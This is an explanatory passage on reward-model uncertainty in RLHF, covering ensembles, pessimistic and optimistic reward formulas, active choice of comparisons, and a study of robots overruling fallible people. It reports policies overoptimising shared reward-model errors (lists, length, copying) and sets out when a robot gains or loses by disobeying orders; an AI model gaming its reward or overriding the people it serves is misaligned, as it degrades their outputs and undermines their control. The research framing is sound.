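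In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. On comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate. The largest judged summaries of Reddit posts correctly 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models built on separately pretrained language models each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

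Members' scores can be compared only if they share a common zero. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the gaps between rewards, so one member could score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than another and still fit the data equally well. The lowest score would then always come from that member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ during training, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. This pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Worst-case planning in Lavaland needed a reference point for the same reason.

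### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning $k$ scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

An agent that gave each ensemble member equal probability and maximised expected reward would use the mean score, so the mean adds no caution. It still reduces error, because the members' independent errors partly cancel out. If five members make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45. The highest score among ten equally good answers is then too high by 0.69 on average, compared with 1.54 for a single member. The minimum and the variance penalty are more cautious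 because they mark an answer down when the members disagree about it.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of people and ensembles of five much smaller reward models. Human labellers typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, so in one version the researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels. In both versions, they used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. All three rules for combining the ensemble's scores raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell when the researchers used the mean, but not when they used the minimum or the variance penalty.

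In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests the policy trained on the mean was finding answers that some members overrated. Four or five members were enough for most of the benefit.

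### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got less encouraging results. They built some ensembles from five separately pretrained language models and others by fine-tuning a single pretrained model five times. They used each ensemble, and a single reward model, to pick the best of several Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with a summary from the starting policy. The pick won 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with the single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score still fell in some runs, though least often with separate pretraining. Ratings from PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on these comparisons, showed more of this decline, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the smaller ones' errors.

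The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse. Subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Most of the ensembles' advantage in these tests therefore seems to have come from averaging out independent errors rather than from caution.

The reward models in an ensemble shared some errors. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the human comparisons, but about half of the policy's replies after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. When the policy was trained for factual accuracy, its news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

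When ensemble members share errors, the spread of their scores can understate how wrong they are. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, and 80% of that variance comes from a part that all the members share. The members' scores then differ from each other with a variance of only 0.2. The error in the mean of five members has a variance of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, because averaging reduces only the independent part. A developer who read the ensemble's spread as its uncertainty would expect errors of about 0.45 and get errors of about 0.92. Adding members would barely help, since the variance can't fall below 0.8. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result, showing that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges on the one that is best under the biased average reward.

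This may also explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. Random label flips don't favour any style of answer, whereas the human comparisons of Reddit summaries slightly favoured longer ones. Every reward model trained on those comparisons could learn that preference and extend it too far.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single calculation. They start from a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a probability distribution $p$ over possible rewards instead of one score. An ensemble supplies a rough version, with equal probability on each member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary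 can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$. Substituting these into the expression in braces turns it into

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log C.$$

Only the first term depends on $Q$, and its minimum is zero, at $Q = Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

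$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case and $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $C = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and so

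$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

Changing both signs gives an optimistic formula:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for a normal distribution. It comes from averaging policies instead of rewards. If the reward were known to be $r$, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ would multiply an answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for each prompt. Averaging that factor over $p$ has the same effect as giving the answer a reward of $\tilde r_{\text{opt}}$. The exponential grows so fast that a small chance of a very high reward counts for a lot.

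Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −3. The mean is 1.8 and the variance is 5.76.

| $\beta$ | Pessimistic formula | Normal approximation | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −1.4 | −1.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | −4.0 | 2.9 |

The adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 45% at $\beta = 5$, and to more than 99.99% at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the normal approximation gives −4.0, which is below every score in the ensemble. (Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which would make it −4.6.) At $\beta = 1$, the approximation is slightly too high instead, because it doesn't account for how far the two low scores lie from the rest.

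Raising one of the possible rewards can never lower the result of the full formula, so it also avoids the flaw that can make Liampas's robot reject a square because it might be worth more. At $\beta = 1$, a square worth 0 or 10 with equal probability counts as 0.69, which is better than a certain 0.

The same ten scores can therefore give −2.2, 1.8 or 2.9, depending on the formula. An agent that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty uses the mean, while an agent that needs to explore may have reason to use the optimistic formula. The pessimistic formula is cautious because its designers added an adversary; disagreement among reward models isn't by itself a reason for caution.

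It is unclear how strong the adversary should be. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave no extra setting to tune. In one reinforcement-learning comparison, however, Coste and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.1, in some cases with a KL penalty of 0.01. With that penalty, the suggestion would give a multiplier of 50. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two strengths need not match, and suspect that tuning the multiplier makes up for badly estimated variances, but they ran no experiments. They also point out that with five ensemble members, the typical error in the variance estimate is about 71% of the variance itself.

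### Does the stated uncertainty match the errors?

A Bayesian reward model can estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) tests, a frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot z$. The weights have a normal prior, and an approximation to Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is then

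$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,\Delta z_i^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the two answers in comparison $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ now sets how narrow the prior is. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature that never differed between compared answers adds 10 to the standard deviation per unit. After 300 comparisons in which only that feature differed, each time by one unit, it adds about 0.06. Unlike an ensemble whose members happen to extrapolate in the same way, this model becomes less certain as answers move away from the comparisons. But it can only do so for features the frozen language model represents. If padding and useful detail produce similar numbers, it will be as confident about one as about the other.

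*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian model with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to get varying scores. Its main ranking scored each method on how often it was confident and right about which of two answers was better, with a deduction for being confident and wrong. The Bayesian model ranked highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Reward models built on a network already trained on 26 million comparisons generally did better than those built on a general-purpose language model. Making the models larger helped less and less, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

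*RewardUQ* also measured calibration, meaning whether answers given an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. For two representative model sizes, all four methods had an average calibration error below 10 percentage points, and true preference rates rarely fell outside the stated bounds. But good calibration on a benchmark is only weak evidence that a penalty will work. The measure for bounds penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that always gave a range from 0 to 100% would get a perfect result, though it would score zero in the main ranking because it is never confident. More seriously, calibration, like accuracy, is an average over a fixed set of answers, so optimisation can still find the rare answers that a reward model is confidently wrong about. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, so its results don't show how reliable the estimates remain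 when a policy is optimised against them.

### Using the uncertainty in training

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did train policies. They left the scores alone and instead multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score. The contribution of an answer $y$ to the objective is then

$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

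so making an answer more likely costs more when its score is less certain. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with the ordinary penalty, for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten, the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. With a larger model, Mistral 7B, it fell from 36% to 7% under one AI judge and from 48% to 41% under another. The average reward was statistically the same under both methods in all seven combinations. The benefit was more consistent results, not better ones on average.

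Two features of the design make these results less convincing. In the six combinations with AI judges, the judge gave each text a range of scores meant to reflect how much people would disagree. Training used random draws from that range, and the researchers treated its midpoint as the true reward, so the stated uncertainty was correct by construction. The GPT-2 experiment was a fairer test because a separate reward model supplied the true reward. But the ensemble's variance on benchmark answers averaged more than 4, so the new penalty was probably also several times stronger overall than the ordinary one. A comparison with a uniformly stronger KL penalty would show how much of the improvement came from tracking uncertainty.

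In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply pessimism without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a lightweight version of the model on each. Apart from a correction for each prompt, it then weights each answer by the lowest probability any version gives it.

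Calculating these weights directly would mean listing every possible answer, which is impossible. PEPO can instead draw an answer from one version and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any version gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the version that proposed it. If three versions give an answer probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1%, and the first one proposes it, PEPO accepts it one time in thirty. Generation slows down when the versions favour different answers, because more answers are rejected. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" after repeated rejections. In their larger experiments, they used a faster approximation that works token by token.

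With ordinary DPO, answers improved for the first few passes through the data and then got worse. PEPO's improved and then levelled off. At their best points in training, PEPO and two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had these win rates against the starting model:

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

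The guarantees for the two earlier methods require knowing how likely each answer was to appear in the comparisons. Developers often don't know this, because other companies' models wrote many of the answers. PEPO bases its caution on disagreement instead, so it doesn't need those probabilities. Its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the answers a good policy would give. If a good policy always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, the relevant factor is 1/0.1 = 10. For ordinary DPO, the factor depends on the worst-covered answer, and would be at least a million if some answer made up a millionth of the data.

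The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers. Even with ten prompts, ten possible answers to each and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 35 versions of the model, while the experiments needed two or three.

### What too much pessimism costs

On two of the models that Barla and colleagues tested, adding versions made the answers worse because each version learned from less data. The minimum score also falls as an ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.51 too low. The ranking stays the same if every answer's score falls equally. But if the members' scores vary more on unusual answers, a larger ensemble penalises those answers more heavily, including the good ones.

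The value of the penalty depends on how often the minority of reward models is right. Suppose the policy can give either an answer that eight reward models score at 3 and two at −3, or a plain answer that all ten score at 1. The pessimistic formula ranks the plain answer higher at $\beta = 1$. If the first answer's true reward is 3 with probability 80% and −3 otherwise, choosing the plain answer gives up 0.8 on average. The plain answer is better on average only if the chance of −3 is above one third. That is quite possible after heavy optimisation, which favours answers that most of the models overrate. It is less likely for an ordinary answer that two models happen to score wrongly.

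Penalising uncertain answers also tends to preserve the uncertainty. Once the policy stops giving an answer, that answer no longer appears in new comparisons, so the developer doesn't find out which reward models were right about it.

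## Choosing which answers people compare

A developer can show people disputed answers and ask which they prefer, instead of training a policy to avoid those answers. Researchers call this active exploration. The passive alternative, common in RLHF, is to ask about whichever two answers the language model produces.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for choosing which answers people compare. The team at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of ordinary offline training on 200,000.

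### Finding an informative question

For each prompt, the current language model writes sixteen answers, which make 120 possible pairs. A reward model then scores each answer with 100 small networks that all take the same internal representation of the text as input. Asghari and colleagues call this an epistemic neural network because the spread of its scores represents a lack of knowledge rather than randomness in people's choices.

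Each small network $z$ turns its scores $r_z$ into a predicted chance that a person would choose answer A over answer B, using the Bradley-Terry model. The system asks about the pair whose predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{A,B}\;\mathrm{Var}_z\big[\sigma\big(r_z(A)-r_z(B)\big)\big].$$

One prompt asked whether a comment expressed positive or negative sentiment. The comment said that about a fifth of the water we take in comes from foods such as lettuce and melons. Of the sixteen answers, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Both classify the comment the same way, so a rater's choice between them gives no information about how to classify it. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral.", the pair with the highest variance, does give that information.

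Some made-up predictions show what the rule detects:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 50% from every network | 50% | 0 |
| First answer clearly better | 99% from every network | 99% | 0 |
| Different meanings | 90% from half the networks, 10% from the rest | 50% | 0.16 |

A point estimate would give the same prediction for the first and third pairs. But the rater's choice in the first pair is random and gives the learner no information, while the choice in the third is evidence for one group of networks over the other. A Bayesian learner that started with equal confidence in both groups would be 90% confident in one of them after a single choice from the third pair. A simpler rule, choosing the pair with the closest average scores, could waste many questions on pairs like the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning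 from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the most similar options are the hardest for people to compare.

The rule uses the variance of the predicted choice, not of the reward. If one network estimates the reward gap between two answers at 4 and another estimates it at 8, the estimates differ a lot. But the networks predict that the better answer will win 98.2% and 99.97% of the time, so one more comparison would do little to show which estimate is right.

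The scores also need to differ on unfamiliar answers, so each of the 100 is the sum of two outputs, one from a network with fixed random weights and one from a network trained on the comparisons. Training offsets the random differences on familiar kinds of answer, so the scores converge there, but the differences remain on unfamiliar ones. As with other ensembles, the networks can still share errors, and the system won't prioritize a pair that all of them score wrongly in the same way.

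### Updating both models

After each batch of 64 prompts, the raters' choices update the reward model, and the reward model then updates the language model. For an answer $A$ paired with an answer $B$, the training signal is

$$P(A \succ B) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. If the reward model gives A a 90% chance of winning and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, training pushes A's probability up with a strength of 0.42 and B's down with a strength of 0.38. Without this "affirmative nudge", performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly also dealt with the collapse, but gave worse results.

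The language model trains on the pair that the rater saw and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers. It then trains on 64 more prompts, using preferences from the reward model alone. A penalty keeps it close to a running average of its own recent versions, so it can gradually move far from where it started.

The system uses the uncertainty from its 100 networks only to choose which answers people compare. It trains the language model with a point estimate of the reward, which comes from a separate output of the reward model.

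### How much of the gain comes from better questions?

Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on good example answers. They used 200,000 prompts for training and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. They compared four methods:

| Method | Which model writes the answers | Which pair the rater sees |
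|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A newly trained model after every 25,600 prompts | Random |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 prompts | Random, from sixteen answers |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 prompts | The pair with the highest variance, from sixteen answers |

The tenfold saving comes from comparing the information-directed method with the offline one, so it combines the benefits of online learning and better choice of pairs. Even with random pairs, the periodic and online methods did much better than the offline one, so a good part of the saving comes from collecting feedback on the model's current answers as it improves. The information-directed method did better than the online one, and the two differed mainly in how they chose pairs, so the gap between them reflects the effect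 of that choice. The information-directed method also used a larger output network for its point estimate, but a larger network did not help the other methods.

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels their method would match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

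using separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. With this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ labels of the new method is proportional to $n^{k}$, where $k$ is the ratio of the two values of $b$. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, $k$ must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times. The offline curve would also have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, and the formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison.

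The experiment also used a reward model to simulate people's choices. Asghari and colleagues built this simulator from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human choices. It is much larger than the Gemma model, and they hoped this would make its preferences as hard to learn as a person's. But its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner was also built on, and it also judged the final answers. A method that learned the simulator's quirks faster would therefore get a higher win rate, even if real people didn't share those quirks.

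### Thompson sampling

Several members of the team had tested a related idea two years earlier. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) kept the language model fixed and used the reward model only to pick the best of 100 answers. The most successful way of choosing which answers to compare was double Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one reward function at random from the posterior and picks the option that is best under it, so each option's chance of being tried equals its probability of being the best. The double version does this twice and requests a comparison of the two answers it picks, drawing again if they are the same.

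Suppose ten networks represent the posterior, and six rank answer A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. People then compare A and B 71% of the time, A and C 22%, and B and C 8%. They never see an answer that no network ranks first, however much its score varies between networks.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many questions to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. The researchers also tried choosing the pair with the highest variance, as the 2026 system does. That worked very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining estimates of clearly poor answers. This problem may matter less in the 2026 system, where the language model improves during training and so produces fewer poor answers.

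### When random pairs do as well

Other groups have had mixed results. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 open models and asked an AI judge to compare one pair for each prompt. When they fine-tuned a model directly on these comparisons, the highest-variance rule and double Thompson sampling both gave worse results than random pairs. Rules that chose pairs likely to differ greatly in quality did much better. One such rule pairs the best answer under one random draw from the posterior with the worst answer under another. Using these rules, the team matched or beat the results from earlier datasets with as little as a sixth of the data.

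A comparison that is informative for a reward model can therefore be a poor training example for a language model. If two excellent answers differ slightly, comparing them may settle which is better but teach the language model little about how to improve. Asghari and colleagues avoid this conflict by choosing a disputed pair for the rater and then also training the language model on the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

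In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their system picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in reward, as implied by the model's own probabilities. Its win rates were no better than those from random pairs, and each cycle of questions and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help in one case, when the researchers trained a small Gemma model to be harmless and random selection sometimes made its general abilities collapse. Under one judge, accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 percentage points on average with random pairs and stayed level with active selection.

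These results don't directly contradict the DeepMind ones. Oh and colleagues did not use an ensemble of reward models, so they did not test whether disagreement between models identifies useful comparisons. They also trained the language model directly on the comparisons, an approach that Asghari and colleagues tried and found uncompetitive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) focuses on learning the reward model and reports consistent gains from choosing pairs, on both real and synthetic data. These studies suggest that choosing good pairs mainly improves the reward model, and that the benefit can disappear if the developer doesn't use one.

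### Optimism and its limits

The main theoretical argument for bold exploration relies on optimism, which means scoring an uncertain option above its average estimate so that the learner tries it. The learner then either benefits from a good option or finds out that it is bad and stops choosing it. This works well when each trial reveals the option's own reward, but a comparison reveals only the gap between two options' rewards.

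Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how optimism can then go wrong. One common method chooses the reward function that maximises

$$\ell(r,D) + \alpha\,\max_\pi J(\pi,r).$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons $D$, and $J$ is the expected reward of a policy relative to some baseline, minus the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ makes the method more optimistic. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, it favors one that predicts a large improvement over the baseline.

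Suppose there are three answers. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have a true reward of 0. The baseline policy usually gives A. If the first comparison happens to be between B and C, the learner has no data on how either compares with A. Its optimistic estimates allow for B and C being far better than A, so its new policy almost always gives B or C. The next comparison is then probably between B and C again, which still provides no data on how they compare with A.

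Li and Yan prove that this can last a very long time. If the learner allows rewards up to $r_{\max}$ and the KL penalty has strength $\tau$, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy falls short of the best one by at least ½ in every round from the second up to round

$$\tfrac12\,e^{r_{\max}/\tau}.$$

Regret (here, the total shortfall over all rounds) therefore grows linearly throughout that period, which lasts about 11,000 rounds if $r_{\max}/\tau$ is 10 and about 240 million if it is 20.

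If the reference model's answers are poor, comparing each new answer only with a reference answer makes it hard to tell which new answer is better, because the new answers nearly always win. Suppose the reference answer has a reward of 0 and two new answers have rewards of 10 and 8. The first would lose to the reference answer about once in 20,000 comparisons, and the second about once in 3,000. A direct comparison between the two new answers would favour the better one 88% of the time.

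Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. For a small error in the estimated chance of winning,

$$\text{error in reward} \approx \frac{\text{error in choice probability}}{\sigma'(d)}, \qquad \sigma'(d) = \sigma(d)\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

where $d$ is the true gap. The slope $\sigma'(d)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-d}$, so the number of comparisons needed to measure a gap grows exponentially with the gap. The standard large-sample formula gives the following numbers for a standard error of 0.5:

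| True gap in reward | Chance that the better answer wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

The solution of Chen and colleagues is to keep finding better opponents. Their algorithm works in stages, and in each stage it compares new answers with those of the policy from the stage before. Its optimism concerns the chance of beating that opponent, not the reward. Even a weak opponent lets the policy improve by a fixed amount, so about $R_{\max}$ stages are enough, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of possible rewards. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs on the order of

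$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, ignoring further logarithmic factors. In this formula $d$ is the number of features, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Earlier guarantees grew exponentially with $R_{\max}$. The seventh power is still large, though. At $R_{\max} = 10$ it is ten million, while $e^{10}$ is only 22,000, and it doesn't become the smaller of the two until $R_{\max}$ is above about 21.

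Li and Yan's remedy is similar. They compare an answer from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and measure optimism relative to recent policies instead of a fixed baseline. They prove their bound only for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers. The bounds on total regret over $T$ rounds compare as follows, leaving out constants and, in the last two rows, logarithms:

| Method | Bound on total regret | In words |
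|---|---|---|
| Best guess with a KL penalty (Wu and colleagues) | $e^{1/\tau}\,d\,\log T$ | Grows very slowly over time, but is large if the penalty is weak |
| Best guess, judged only by its top-ranked answer (Kang) | Constant | Stays finite however long learning continues, if the best answer leads by a clear margin |
| Earlier optimistic methods | $\sqrt T$ times a factor exponential in $r_{\max}/\tau$ | Grows moderately over time, but can be huge if rewards vary widely |
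| Li and Yan | $T^{(\tau+1)/(\tau+2)}$ times a polynomial factor | Grows slightly faster over time, without the exponential factor |

In the first row, $d$ measures the complexity of the set of candidate preference models. With $\tau = 0.1$, Li and Yan's exponent is 0.52, so over a million rounds the part that depends on $T$ is about 1,400, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$. They suspect that avoiding the exponential factor always requires somewhat faster growth in $T$.

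The first two rows show that a learner doesn't always need optimism, because the KL penalty already keeps its answers varied. In small simulations with six possible answers, Wu and colleagues found that optimism lowered total regret only slightly. The effect can also be small in language models. After Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with optimism for three rounds, its answers beat the starting model's 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training on fresh comparisons.

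Researchers are also looking for less aggressive forms of optimism. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces a uniform exploration bonus with one that depends on the data already collected. Thompson sampling needs no explicit bonus. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a random draw has a constant chance of being optimistic, which is enough for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

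### Why boldness is cheap here

In the DeepMind experiments, raters only compare answers, and nobody follows an unusual answer's advice or runs its code. Each comparison costs about the same, so a bad answer wastes at most one label, and the developer can choose comparisons purely for what they reveal.

The bounds in the last table count the shortfall of every policy used during learning. A developer who will release only the final policy cares only about that policy's shortfall, called simple regret, so the bounds overstate the loss from exploring in this case. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, uses a variant of Thompson sampling to find a good final policy. It proves the first Bayesian guarantees on simple regret for learning from comparisons between whole sequences of actions.

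The calculation changes when someone uses the answer. Suppose that learning about an unusual answer is worth $V$ to future users, and that the answer has a probability $q$ of causing harm $H$ to the person who receives it. If it has no other advantage over the usual answer, trying it is worthwhile only if

$$V > qH.$$

With $V = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, the harm must be below 100. A mistaken medicine dose is unlikely to do nearly that much harm to a rater who only reads it, but it might do more to a patient who takes it. A chat service that collects comparisons from its own users therefore risks more harm than one that pays raters, even if both use the same algorithm. The developer can explore boldly with raters before release, then apply the pessimistic formula to the same ensemble once people rely on the answers.

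Asghari and colleagues suggest extending their method to software agents, whose actions have delayed consequences. Two ways to free up disk space may look equally good until one deletes a file that somebody needs. If the rater has to see the results, the agent must carry out both, and some mistakes cannot be undone. Running both on a copy of the system would avoid that risk, provided that the copy behaves like the original. The agent could also ask people to compare written plans before it acts. This takes little more effort than comparing chat answers, but the rater has to predict what each plan would do and may approve the one that deletes the file.

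## Learning from people who make systematic mistakes

Choosing better questions helps only if the answers are informative, and people can make the same mistake repeatedly. The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as random, so it assumes that for any two options, people choose the better one more than half the time. A traveller who habitually clicks on the first flight in a list can break that assumption.

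Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how far a robot should trust a fallible person. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows the reward weights $\theta$. The person orders action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\phi(a)/\beta},$$

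where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The robot can use past orders to estimate $\theta$, then take whichever action is best under its estimate.

### Why overruling a person can help

Suppose a traveller orders the right flight 70% of the time and otherwise makes a random mistake. An assistant that always obeys will book the right flight 70% of the time, but one that works out from past orders what the traveller wants can eventually get it right every time.

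Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the posterior mean never does worse on average than an obedient one, provided its model is correct. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It does strictly better on average unless the person never makes mistakes. The less reliable the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because each order is weaker evidence.

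In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with ten features each, and $\beta$ was 2. It used a maximum-likelihood estimate, which takes less computation than the posterior mean. The robot's advantage over an obedient robot approached the highest possible value, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the traveller has long legs, and the assistant's model includes price but not legroom. On 60% of lists the cheapest flight is the best one, and on the rest a more expensive flight with more legroom is better. The traveller orders the better flight 90% of the time, and so orders the cheapest flight 58% of the time. The assistant concludes that the traveller likes low prices and makes many mistakes, so it always books the cheapest flight. It is right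 60% of the time, while an obedient assistant would be right 90% of the time.

In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a robot that always obeys. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. The extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order as sensible, and after enough orders it learns that those features don't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

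A wrong value of $\beta$ does less damage. A person's orders depend only on the ratio $\theta/\beta$, so a robot that assumes twice the true $\beta$ will estimate weights twice as large, which rank the actions in the same way. This holds for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is in this respect safer than the posterior mean, where $\beta$ also determines how far the evidence moves the robot from its prior.

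### Ten answers and a wrong conclusion

Errors that favour one answer are more serious than a wrong noise level. Suppose a traveller prefers a direct flight, B, to a flight with a stop, A. The booking site always lists A first, and the traveller's habit of clicking on the first result leads them to choose A 70% of the time. The assistant assumes that each choice has an independent 30% chance of being a mistake. It starts with equal confidence in the two possible preferences, and each choice multiplies the odds by 7/3 in favour of the chosen flight. In a typical run of ten choices, its beliefs change as follows:

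| Choice number | Flight chosen | Probability that the traveller prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70% |
| 2 | A | 84% |
| 3 | B | 70% |
| 4 | A | 84% |
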